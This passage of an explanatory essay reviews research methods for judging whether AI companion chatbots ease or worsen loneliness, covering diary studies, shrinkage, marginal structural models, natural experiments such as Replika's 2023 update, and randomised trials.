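The most direct evidence is still the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, in which people felt less lonely just after using a companion. Another study in the paper found that people underestimate how much a companion eases their loneliness, which is a good reason to ask them how lonely they feel at the time instead of asking later whether the chatbot helped.

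Feeling better after each conversation does not necessarily lead to lasting improvement. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students who chatted with a chatbot reported less negative mood afterwards than students who wrote in a journal. But at the end of the two weeks, only students who had texted another student were less lonely.

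*Generative Confidants* (2026) used diaries to ask people who had sought emotional support from AI what led them to it and how much they trusted the chatbot during the conversation. Diary entries about conversations cannot show how the same people felt on days without a conversation. Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness*, let 19 psychology students choose between a chatbot and a psychologist. The researchers measured loneliness with a standard scale, but used the diaries for the students' own descriptions of the experience.

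Several studies have followed people through repeated conversations with a chatbot built for research. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) planned to collect at least four weeks of data, because earlier work suggested that shorter studies miss changes that speed up, slow down or reverse. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalisation affects how close people feel to a chatbot. It randomly assigned them to three conditions that differed in how much personal information the chatbot kept or could use.

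Sumida and colleagues, who followed 24 students through ten short sessions with a voice chatbot, also looked for sudden changes in ratings. They called a change between neighbouring sessions a "crash" if it was more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a "surge" if it was more than one standard deviation above. Across 202 pairs of sessions, enjoyment crashed 21 times and surged 28 times. These counts are not evidence of real turning points, because about 16% of changes would pass the threshold in each direction if changes followed a bell curve. The ratings after a surge or crash are more informative. Students who suddenly enjoyed the sessions more tended to go on enjoying them, while those who suddenly enjoyed them less did not recover as reliably.

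The threshold was also nearly the same for everyone, so a student whose ratings varied a lot would have more crashes than a student with steady ratings, even if a smaller drop meant more for the steady student. Some crashes were easier to predict from changes from the student's own usual behaviour than to detect afterwards.

The better-developed diary studies of AI use come from workplaces. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026) followed 173 US employees for ten days. On days when they felt AI supported more of their work, they were more likely to see that work as a challenge, which was associated with more innovation. They were also more likely to see it as a hindrance, which was associated with anxiety about losing their jobs and cynicism about their employer. People who thought well of AI systems were less likely to see the work as a hindrance. An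 earlier diary study, *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* (2025), likewise found that employees gained knowledge from frequent use but also felt overloaded with information, which made it harder to recover from work.

The two workplace studies show how one kind of use can have both good and bad effects on the same day, so a single average for "wellbeing" could be near zero even if both effects were substantial. They provide little evidence about companionship or loneliness.

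### Smartphone logs and the Twitter diary

*Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) combined self-reports prompted by phone with automatic records of which apps people used. The largest sample, collected in Spain in 2022, had 225 people and 7,874 reports, or about 35 per person. Two Dutch samples had 17 and 13 people, but well over 100 reports per person.

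The logs recorded when people used their phones, so the researchers could look separately at the hour before each prompt and the hour after it. People tended to feel slightly worse and lonelier when they had used their phones more than usual in the hour before, especially for social media. When they felt lonelier than usual, they also tended to use their phones more in the next hour. These links were all weak, with standardised slopes between 0.00 and 0.08. Taken alone, a slope of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how people feel from one prompt to the next.

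The link between social media use and later loneliness was stronger in people who were generally lonelier. This is a difference in within-person slopes, not a between-person association.

Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht reported both within-person and between-person associations in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*. In spring 2021 they prompted 252 American Twitter users five times a day for a week and collected 6,218 reports. In each report, users said whether they had used Twitter in the past half hour and how they had felt. The table gives the results in standard deviations of each outcome, with 95% intervals.

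| Outcome | Within-person: reports with Twitter use compared with the same person's other reports | Between-person: someone always on Twitter compared with someone never on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.04) | No clear association |
| Loneliness | No clear association | +0.42 (0.05 to 0.78) |
| Boredom | +0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | +0.50 (0.18 to 0.83) |
| Sense of belonging | +0.11 (0.04 to 0.17) | No clear association |
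| Anxiety | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | +0.16 (−0.18 to 0.50) |

(The paper labels the loneliness figure as within-person in one place, but its text makes clear that it compares people with each other.)

The between-person figures look larger partly because of the units. Usual use is the share of reports in which someone had been on Twitter, so the slope is the difference between a person at 100% and a person at 0%. People averaged 27%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Two users who differed by 21 points would differ in loneliness by 0.42 × 0.21, or about 0.09 standard deviations.

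The within-person drop in wellbeing was about two thirds the size of the rise people reported after talking to someone in person (0.15). Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suggest that such effects do not last long enough to show up in comparisons between people. The study could not really test this, because its sample was only large enough to reliably detect between-person differences of about 0.35 or more. If every half hour on Twitter lowered wellbeing by 0.10 and the effect then vanished, someone who was always on Twitter would have wellbeing only 0.10 lower than someone who never was.

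People also reported their Twitter use and their feelings for the same half hour, so they may have gone to Twitter because they already felt low. Using Twitter to escape from stressful events was associated with a larger drop in wellbeing (−0.25), as you would expect if the events themselves were at least partly responsible. The researchers had abandoned their registered plan and explored the data instead, so these results need confirming.

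The slope relating Twitter use to wellbeing varied a lot from person to person. Many people reported higher wellbeing when they had used Twitter, although the average slope was negative. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tested whether age, gender or personality explained these differences, and found no evidence that any of them did.

### The claim that a tenth of adolescents feel worse

For a 2020 study of this variation, Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues asked 63 adolescents several times a day how happy they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7, and whether they had used social media in the past hour. They then used a multilevel model to estimate a slope for each adolescent relating happiness to passive use, which means looking at other people's posts without posting. They counted standardised slopes below −0.1 as negative, those above 0.1 as positive and the rest as no effect. They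 reported that 46% of the adolescents felt better after passive use, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different.

Valkenburg and colleagues argued from such results that researchers should study how social media affects particular people, because an average over people who respond differently may describe few of them. This approach is also appealing for research on chatbots. If one user in ten became lonelier with use, a parent or a regulator would want to know, even if the average user became no lonelier.

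Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski reanalysed the data in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*. They first objected to how the slopes had been counted, because each adolescent had given only about 34 answers, which left each slope very uncertain. The smallest change in wellbeing that people notice is roughly 0.14 points, so they checked which slopes lay outside the range of −0.14 to 0.14 with 95% confidence. Only one of the 63 did, and it was positive.

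Results for the other 62 were inconclusive, which is different from showing no effect. If the interval for someone's slope runs from −0.5 to 0.6, the data are compatible with a noticeable harm, a noticeable benefit or no effect. The original count included many such people in the "no effect" group.

### How noise changes the count

An invented example with chatbots shows how far a count can go wrong. Suppose each extra hour of use makes some people lonelier and others less lonely. The true slopes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 points of loneliness per hour and a standard deviation of 0.10, and researchers call any slope above 0.15 harmful. That threshold is

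(0.15 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 1.3

standard deviations above the mean, so 9.7% of people have harmful slopes.

Now suppose a diary estimates each person's slope separately, with a standard error of 0.15. If use varies by about an hour from day to day and the unexplained part of loneliness by about a point, this takes roughly 45 answers per person. The errors spread the estimates out, and their standard deviation becomes

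√(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18

The threshold is now only 0.13 / 0.18 = 0.72 standard deviations above the mean, so 24% of the estimates exceed it. More than twice as many users appear to be harmed as actually are.

Counting the estimates above 0.15 also misclassifies many users. In a sample of 1,000 users, 97 have true slopes that are harmful and about 235 have estimated slopes above 0.15, but only about 60 are in both groups. About three quarters of the users the researchers would identify as harmed have true slopes below the threshold, and the researchers would miss about 37 users whose true slopes are harmful.

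The standard error falls slowly as each person gives more answers. Cutting it to 0.05 would take about 400 answers per person, which is more than a year of daily diaries, and the count would still be 12%.

### Shrinkage

Multilevel models do not estimate each person's slope separately. They pull each estimate towards the average, and pull harder when the person's own data are noisy. This is called *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*. In the simplest case,

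shrunken slope = average slope + r × (separate estimate − average slope)

where r is the share of the variance in the separate estimates that reflects true differences between people. In the example, r is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.31. Someone with a separate estimate of 0.30 gets a shrunken slope of 0.02 + 0.31 × 0.28 = 0.11.

Extreme slopes are rare, so an estimate of 0.30 is more likely to come from someone with a moderate slope and an unlucky set of days than from someone whose true slope is that extreme. Shrunken slopes are therefore better guesses about individuals, with a typical error of 0.08 in this example, compared with 0.15 for the separate estimates.

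Shrunken slopes are not a good way to count how many people exceed a threshold, because they vary less than true slopes. Their standard deviation here is only 0.055, so just 1% of them are above the threshold of 0.15. A user with a true slope of 0.30, twice the threshold, would on average get a shrunken slope of 0.11.

| What researchers count | Share above 0.15 |
|---|---|
| True slopes, which nobody can observe | 9.7% |
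| A separate estimate for each person | 24% |
| Shrunken slopes | 1% |
| Shrunken slopes that are above 0.15 with 95% confidence | Almost none |

The last row shows why it isn't reassuring that only one of the 63 adolescents had a conclusive slope. A test that strict would almost certainly identify nobody in a sample of 1,000 users, even if 97 of them had harmful slopes.

To estimate the share of people above a threshold, Vuorre and colleagues recommend using the mean and standard deviation that the model estimates for the whole population. In the invented example these would be 0.02 and 0.10 if the model estimated them correctly, and the answer would be 9.7%. For the adolescents, the model estimated a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.42, while the shrunken slopes had a standard deviation of only 0.27. The new percentages differ considerably from the original ones:

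| Slope for passive use | Original count | Vuorre and colleagues' estimate for the population (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10% | 23% (8 to 39) |
| No noticeable effect | 44% | 24% (17 to 37) |
| Positive | 46% | 53% (36 to 69) |

The two analyses used slightly different thresholds, but that explains little of the change in the negative group. In a bell curve with a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.27, 13% of slopes would fall below −0.14, so most of the rise to 23% comes from undoing the shrinkage.

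The correction therefore supports part of the claim it criticises. The interval for the standard deviation ran from 0.25 to 0.61, so the adolescents' slopes did differ, and perhaps twice as many were negative as Beyens and colleagues had reported. The data cannot show which adolescents had negative slopes, and they narrow the share only to between a twelfth and two fifths.

Even that range depends on the assumption that slopes follow a bell curve. A mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the chatbot example, could also describe a population in which half the users have a slope of −0.08 and half have 0.12, so that nobody is above the 0.15 threshold. Or 4% of users could have a slope of 0.51, more than three times the threshold, while everyone else has a slope of zero. With a few dozen noisy answers per person, researchers would struggle to tell either population from one whose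 slopes follow a bell curve.

### Evidence that would establish a harmed minority

Many people can have large slopes even when the average is small. If the average is 0.02 and slopes follow the bell curve above, about 97,000 in a million users would have slopes above 0.15 and about 45,000 would have slopes below −0.15. The average would be equally small if nobody's slope were far from zero, so researchers need to estimate the spread and report how uncertain that estimate is. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the share of users with slopes above 0.15 would range from 0.5% to 19%.

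Repeating the diary can help check whether slopes are lasting characteristics of people. If they are, people with high estimates in one month should tend to have high estimates in another. In the example, the two sets of estimates would correlate at 0.31, while pure noise would give a correlation of zero. The 24% of users with first-month estimates above 0.15 would average 0.26 in that month but 0.09 in the second. The first figure would be partly luck, so the fall would not mean that these users had recovered. The second figure is the fair estimate for the group, and is still well above the overall average of 0.02.

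Researchers can also predict who will be worse off. Vuorre and colleagues favour this approach because nobody had proposed that social media affects everyone identically, and showing that effects vary explains nothing by itself. It also needs far less data from each person. Suppose lonely people make up a quarter of users and have an average slope of 0.08, while everyone else averages zero. The overall average is again 0.02. A diary study of 100 lonely users would estimate their average slope with a standard error of about 0.02, enough to distinguish it clearly from zero, even though hardly any individual's slope would be conclusive.

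General loneliness is a reasonable candidate for predicting how chatbots' effects differ from person to person, because Elmer and colleagues found a stronger link between social media use and momentary loneliness in people who were lonelier in general. Researchers would have to test this in a new sample of chatbot users. Good predictors may be hard to find, since age, gender and personality explained none of the differences between people in the Twitter diary.

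None of this would show that chatbots caused the difference. Vuorre and colleagues point out that people's slopes may vary because confounding varies. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone, but one user in ten turns to them on evenings after a quarrel. Those users will be lonelier on days of heavier use, and a second diary study will find the same pattern in the same people. A researcher could predict who they are by asking how often they quarrel. To find out whether chatbots harm them, the researcher would need to see what happens when their use changes for a reason unrelated to how their day has gone.

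## From within-person association to cause: changing circumstances and natural experiments

Comparing a person with themselves removes the influence of whatever stays constant about them, but not of things that change. Suppose a quarrel makes a user 2 points lonelier and leads them to spend an extra hour with a chatbot, and each hour with the chatbot reduces loneliness by half a point. The user is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points lonelier on days with a quarrel than on other days. If the user's hours never change for any other reason, the within-person slope is +1.5 points per hour, even though each hour reduces loneliness by 0.5 points.

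The quarrel is a *time-varying confounder*, something that changes over time and affects both use and outcome. Most people's use also varies for other reasons, such as a free evening, and the slope then depends on how much of the variation comes from quarrels:

within-person slope = −0.5 + 2 × (share of the variance in use that comes from quarrels)

If the share is a tenth, the slope is −0.3, which has the right sign but is too weak. The slope is zero if the share is a quarter, and +0.5 if it is a half. A researcher who had recorded the quarrels could compare quarrel days only with each other, and would get the correct −0.5.

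Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a woman who was working with a therapist to cut the time she spent with her ChatGPT companion from 15 hours a day to eight. If she became less lonely as she cut down, the therapy could be the reason, and her record alone would not be enough to separate its effect from that of using the chatbot less.

Rohrer and Murayama conclude that within-person data are neither necessary nor sufficient for finding causes, and set out what a researcher must assume to read an ordinary within-person slope as an effect, including the following:

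- The analysis accounts for everything that changes over time and affects both use and loneliness.
- Stable characteristics have constant effects. Living alone may matter more at Christmas than in June, in which case it can still distort comparisons within a person.
- Earlier loneliness does not affect later use, and earlier use does not affect later loneliness.

Relating today's loneliness to yesterday's use does not necessarily remove confounding. In Rohrer and Murayama's example, a party makes someone talkative at once but lifts their mood for several days. Similarly, a quarrel on Monday may lead someone to use a chatbot that evening and hurt more on Tuesday, when the other person still hasn't called. Adjusting for Monday's loneliness would remove only the hurt that the person already felt on Monday.

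### Feedback between use and loneliness

A chatbot may make someone less lonely this week, and their loneliness at the end of the week may affect how much they use it the next week. Loneliness is then both a result of earlier use and a confounder of the effect of later use. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain that ordinary regression can fail when a variable plays both roles, whether or not the regression adjusts for it.

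Suppose 800 people each toss a coin to decide whether to use a chatbot heavily or lightly for a week. Heavy use reduces loneliness, so at the end of the week 100 of the 400 heavy users are lonely, compared with 300 of the 400 light users. In the second week people choose their own level of use, and 90% of the lonely people use the chatbot heavily, compared with 30% of the others. The table shows the people who kept the same level of use in both weeks.

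| Use in both weeks | After week 1 | People | Chance of their week 2 use | Loneliness after week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Lonely | 90 | 90% | 6 |
| Heavy | Not lonely | 90 | 30% | 2 |
| Light | Lonely | 30 | 10% | 7 |
| Light | Not lonely | 70 | 70% | 3 |

If everyone had used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, a quarter of them would have been lonely after the first week, and the final average would have been 3. If everyone had used it lightly in both weeks, three quarters would have been lonely after the first week, and the final average would have been 6. So the effect of two heavy weeks, compared with two light weeks, is −3.

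A simple comparison of the two groups in the table gives averages of 4 and 4.2, a difference of only −0.2. Two weeks of heavy use look almost useless because most of the people who kept to light use weren't lonely.

Adjusting for loneliness after the first week gives −1, since lonely people score 6 or 7 and the others 2 or 3. This is the effect of the second week alone. Heavy use in the first week kept many people from becoming lonely, but the adjusted analysis leaves out this benefit because it compares only people who were equally lonely at the end of that week.

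Adjustment can even produce an association when use has no effect on the final outcome. Suppose a chatbot relieves loneliness for a week and the relief then disappears. People who are lonely after a week of heavy use are lonely despite the relief, so they are more likely than equally lonely light users to have some lasting trouble, such as a failing marriage. They will probably be lonelier later, and heavy use will wrongly appear to be the cause.

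### Marginal structural models

Robins and colleagues' solution is to use the variable in the middle to weight people instead of adding it to the regression. It works as follows:

1. Choose the patterns of use to compare, such as two heavy weeks and two light ones, and write a model of what the average outcome would be if everyone followed each pattern. This is the *marginal structural model*. It is "marginal" because it concerns averages over the whole population and "structural" because it concerns what would happen under each pattern.
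2. For each person and each week, estimate the probability of the use they actually had, given their earlier use, their earlier loneliness and whatever else the study recorded.
3. Multiply each person's probabilities together and divide 1 by the result. This is the person's weight.
4. Relate the final outcome to use alone, counting each person according to their weight.

In the example, first-week use was decided by a coin toss, so its probability is the same for everyone and can be ignored. The 30 lonely people who used the chatbot lightly in both weeks had a 10% chance of light use in the second week, so each counts as 10 people, for a total of 300. The 70 who were not lonely count as 100. The weighted light users therefore have the same mix of lonely and other people as the original 400 light users, and their average is 6. Weighted the same way, the heavy users count as 100 lonely people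 and 300 others, with an average of 3. The difference is −3, which is correct.

Weights can become very large in long studies. Someone with a 50% chance of using a chatbot each day for two weeks would have a weight of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and a few such people could largely determine the result. Robins and colleagues recommend *stabilised weights*, which replace the 1 in the third step with the person's probability of the same use given their earlier use alone. If that probability were also 50% each day, the weight would be 1.

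The method can reverse a conclusion. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, applied it to an early HIV drug. Doctors tended to give such drugs to patients who were doing badly, and the drugs then affected how the patients did. In the figures that Sterne quotes in *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, the death rate was 3.6 times as high with treatment as without it. Standard adjustment for patients' condition at the start reduced this ratio to 2.3. A marginal structural model gave 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), which suggests that treatment saved lives.

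Researchers could apply the same method to a diary or panel study of chatbot users, but only if they have measured everything that affects both later use and later loneliness, which no test can confirm. For example, the weights cannot correct for quarrels that people did not report. The model used to predict who uses the chatbot, and when, must also be correct. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* shows that errors in either that model or the outcome model can bias the result.

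Whatever a person's recorded history, they must also have some chance of each level of use. This condition is called *positivity*, and *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* gives its formal definition. If every lonely person used the chatbot heavily, there would be no lonely light users to count more than once. Robins and colleagues give the example of factory workers on leave, who are never exposed to the chemical under study.

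The method also does not automatically remove unmeasured stable traits. *Within-Person Variability Score-Based Causal Inference* (Usami, 2023) proposes a two-step method that controls for these traits while estimating the joint effects of treatments that change over time. A marginal structural model also cannot show whether a chatbot helps more on lonely days than on other days, because loneliness changes during the study. Robins and colleagues recommend structural nested models for such questions.

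Weighting can help with dropout too. Researchers estimate each person's chance of staying in the study, then give more weight to participants who stayed even though similar people tended to leave. This works only if the study recorded the reasons for leaving.

### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Researchers rarely know everything that leads people to a chatbot. They can instead look for events that change people's use, or the chatbot itself, for reasons that have nothing to do with how anyone's day has gone. These are *natural experiments*. A common way to analyse them is *difference-in-differences*:

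effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in a comparison group)

Suppose an update makes one companion app colder toward its users. Their average loneliness rises from 5.0 to 5.6, while the average among users of an unchanged app rises from 4.5 to 4.7. The update's estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. Subtracting each group's earlier score removes stable differences between the groups, and subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the weather.

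The main assumption is *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Researchers can check whether the groups changed in parallel before the update, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate is an average for the people whose app changed, and people who use other apps might have reacted differently.

The effect researchers estimate also depends on what changed the person's use. Rohrer and Murayama repeat a point made in obesity research. Dieting, exercising and losing a limb can all reduce a person's weight, but they would not have the same effect on how long the person lives. Similarly, an outage, a retired model and a decision to cut down can each reduce someone's chatbot use by an hour but have very different effects on how they feel.

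### Changes to Replika and ChatGPT

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, so companions that had been returning users' flirtation began to deflect it.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 3,072 posts in Replika forums on Reddit from the weeks before 3 February with 9,721 from the rest of the month. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. Total posts roughly quadrupled, so the share that were negative rose less steeply, from about 25% to 38%.

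The same weeks of 2022 served as a comparison. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 12 points. A second comparison, with an update in June 2023, gave 15 points. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the forums would otherwise have changed in February 2023 much as they did in the comparison periods. They also include the effects of everything that happened at once: the lost feature, the age checks, the news from Italy and users' uncertainty about how long the change would last.

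De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from before and after, rather than following the same people. Suppose the usual 93 posts a day had continued as before, with 25% of them negative, and the extra 281 a day had come from people who didn't normally post. If 42% of the extra posts were negative, the overall negative share would be 38%, even with no change among the regular posters. Following only people who posted both before and after would remove this problem, but it would leave out anyone who stopped posting. The posts came from 3,784 people, while Replika had 2.5 million active users according to the paper, so we can't tell from the results how many users were upset.

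Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, but in 32 of those the writer attributed the struggles to changes in their Replika. The writers' explanations can be wrong, but they make it less likely that the timing was a coincidence.

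De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work cannot establish causation, so they also randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different versions of an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold expected to mourn much more than those who imagined no change (51 versus 8 on a 100-point scale). Expected mourning over a cold companion fell to 39 if users could restore the old one. This is good evidence of what users expect to feel, which may differ from what they would feel a month after such an update.

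A newer study by De Freitas's team also covered the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a model that many users had found warmer. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team analysed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. The starting figure for Replika is only about half that in the earlier analysis, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, so some users may have reacted before the launch, which would make the change look smaller.

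Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forums and 15% in the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health. De Freitas told Boles that people who post on Reddit may have fewer friends offline, and predicted that the average user would react less strongly.

Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a campaign against the retirement of GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to the model, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Because the posts came from a protest, this figure can't be used as the share of all ChatGPT users who were attached. Lai argues that being forced to switch was a major reason for the protest, so people who choose to give up a model might feel quite differently about it.

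Users can also soften the effect of an update. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which drew on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that people try to preserve their companions through model updates, for example by telling the chatbot how to behave. A before-and-after comparison therefore averages over people who lost their companion and people who partly rebuilt it.

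Grief after an update suggests that people had become attached, but it does not show that the companion had been bad for them, since someone may be upset to lose a chatbot that was doing them good. The effect of losing a companion is also not simply the reverse of the effect of starting to use one.

### Reddit users before and after they joined Replika forums

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to estimate the effect of starting to use an AI companion. This is the analysis of nearly 2,000 Replika users that HIIT summarised. The researchers found people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on Reddit, and compared their posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The two comparison groups were people who posted about other AI products, such as ChatGPT or Alexa, and people who posted in general forums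 about films and cute animals, but not about AI.

The researchers used each person's posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress to estimate the probability that the person belonged to the Replika group, then matched and compared people with similar probabilities. They combined this matching with difference-in-differences, and used software to identify signs of loneliness and other problems in the posts.

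Signs of loneliness rose by 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than among users of other AI products, and by 0.44 points more than in the group that did not post about AI. For suicidal thoughts, the differences were 0.95 and 0.61 points. The results for depression were less consistent. Replika users had a larger rise than users of other AI products in the regression, but there was no clear difference in the matched comparison.

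In the matched comparison, loneliness in Replika users' posts rose by an average of only 0.03, while it fell by 0.47 among users of other AI products and by 0.30 in the group that did not post about AI. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the falls in the comparison groups. The gap counts as harm only if Replika users would otherwise have become less lonely too. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this more plausible but does not prove it.

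The starting date is a more serious problem. A person's first post in a Replika forum is treated as the start of their use, but some people may have used the app for months before posting about it. The researchers searched for posts from January 2023 onwards, which includes the weeks when many users posted in distress about the loss of erotic roleplay. Existing users who first posted because of that loss would be counted as new users.

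Posting in the Replika forums could also raise the scores by itself. Yuan and colleagues collected people's whole Reddit timelines, which would include their posts in those forums. If someone explains there that they downloaded the app because they were lonely, that post shows signs of loneliness and by definition comes after the starting date. Repeating the analysis without the forum posts would show how much they affect the scores.

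Matching cannot adjust for circumstances that don't show up in earlier posts. If someone's partner leaves them in March and they turn to Replika in April, their posts from the previous year may look like those of a happily married person. The estimated effect of Replika will then include the effects of the separation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such life events may have influenced their results. Even without these problems, the estimate would apply to people who discuss their Replika on Reddit, and companions might have different effects on users who don't.

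### Outages, sign-up dates and age limits

Some events could separate chatbot use from users' circumstances more cleanly. The table describes three comparisons that researchers could make.

| Event | Who to compare | What to assume | Whose effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage lasting an evening | Users of the affected chatbot with users of one that kept working, before and during the outage | The two groups' moods would otherwise have changed equally | People who would have used the chatbot that evening |
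| Replika's offer in March 2023 to restore old companions, open only to people who had joined before 1 February | People who joined just before that date with people who joined just after | People who joined a few days apart were alike | Very new users |
| A minimum age of 18 | People just under 18 with people just over | Nothing else that affects loneliness changes at 18 | People aged about 18 |

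Suppose an outage reduces use by 0.6 hours and raises loneliness by 0.15 points, relative to the comparison group. Dividing the rise in loneliness by the hours lost gives 0.25 points per hour. This is the effect of losing an hour of use only if the outage affected people in no other way. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers' experiences of going without language models, illustrates that people also depend on chatbots for their jobs. An outage could therefore make someone miss a deadline, which could worsen their mood that evening. Some outages also affect more than chatbots. The study cites one at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that disrupted many major online services.

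An outage shows what happens when people unexpectedly lose a chatbot for a few hours. A dependent user might feel worse during those hours and still benefit from quitting permanently.

The comparisons based on dates and ages use *regression discontinuity*, which compares people on either side of a cut-off. Replika users who joined within a few days of 1 February had little time to become attached before the update on 3 February. Even if the offer made no difference to them, it might have mattered a great deal to people who had been with their companions for years.

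If chatbots had an age limit of 18, researchers could compare 17- and 18-year-olds, but many people also leave school at about 18, which could change how lonely they are. To account for this, researchers could measure the gap in loneliness between the two ages before the rule began and subtract it from the gap afterwards. Teenagers may also lie about their age or switch to another chatbot. The comparison would then estimate the effect of the rule, which is what a government would want to know, but it would understate the effect of stopping chatbot use.

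## Randomised trials of chatbot use

In a randomised trial, researchers change people's chatbot use instead of waiting for an outage or an update to change it. If a coin toss decides who gives up a chatbot for a month, quarrels, breakups and illnesses, including those nobody recorded, will be about equally common in both groups.

A trial compares different people, but the result is not a between-person association, because the groups' usual levels differ only by chance. Let Y(1) be how lonely someone would be with the chatbot, and Y(0) how lonely they would be without it. The reasoning goes as follows:

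1. The people who get the chatbot are a random sample of everyone in the trial, so their average loneliness estimates the average of Y(1) for everyone.
2. The people who don't get it are also a random sample, so their average estimates the average of Y(0) for everyone.
3. Subtracting one average from the other gives the same answer as working out Y(1) − Y(0) for each person and averaging the results.

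The third step works only for averages. It does not reveal how much the effects vary or how many people the chatbot harms. Suppose a trial includes four types of people in equal numbers, and a chatbot could affect them in either of two ways:

| Type | Loneliness without the chatbot | With it, if everyone reacts alike | With it, if it harms only type G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| H | 4 | 5 | 3 |
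| J | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| K | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Suppose people's loneliness scores would be 2, 4, 6 and 8 without a chatbot and 3, 5, 7 and 9 with it, with a quarter of people at each score. The average effect is +1. Everyone might become one point lonelier, or a quarter of people might become seven points lonelier while everyone else becomes one point less lonely. Researchers see each person either with the chatbot or without it, so their data would look the same in both cases, however many people took part.

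Researchers could learn more by measuring loneliness before the trial. If type G people had the lowest initial scores, researchers could compare the least lonely people in the two groups and would find an effect of +7. This is still an average across type G people, and researchers can find it only if they have measured something that distinguishes type G people from other participants.

### One trial, two kinds of result

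Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and separately to one of three subjects: anything the person liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how history shaped modern technology). The combinations made nine conditions.

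The later version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less.

Only the first of these results is based on random assignment. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that could not account for a breakup or other trouble during the study.

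The finding about heavy users received much of the attention. Fortune (2025) began its report by suggesting that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier, and mentioned both the trial and a companion analysis of ChatGPT logs. The trial did not test this suggestion, though readers could easily have assumed that it had. To test it, researchers would have had to assign the amount of use, for example by asking some people to talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for forty.

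The abstract also changed between versions. The March 2025 version reported that voice chatbots at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The later version reports no significant effects of the conditions.

The earlier analysis had adjusted for minutes of use, which the conditions had changed. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the type of chatbot has no effect on loneliness, but lonelier people talk for longer, so that each extra minute goes with 0.03 points more loneliness. Suppose also that the engaging voice adds 1.8 minutes to everyone's use. Someone who talks for six minutes by voice would have talked for 4.2 minutes by text,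 so they are probably less lonely than someone who talks for six minutes by text. Among people with equal minutes, the voice users will be about 0.05 points less lonely (1.8 × 0.03), even though the voice had no effect. The differences in the first version were 0.03 and 0.04, so this kind of error could account for them.

Every participant in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial used a chatbot, so the trial can show whether one kind of chatbot is better than another, but not whether people would have been better off with none. Average loneliness fell slightly, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this.

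### Comparisons with people who did not use a chatbot

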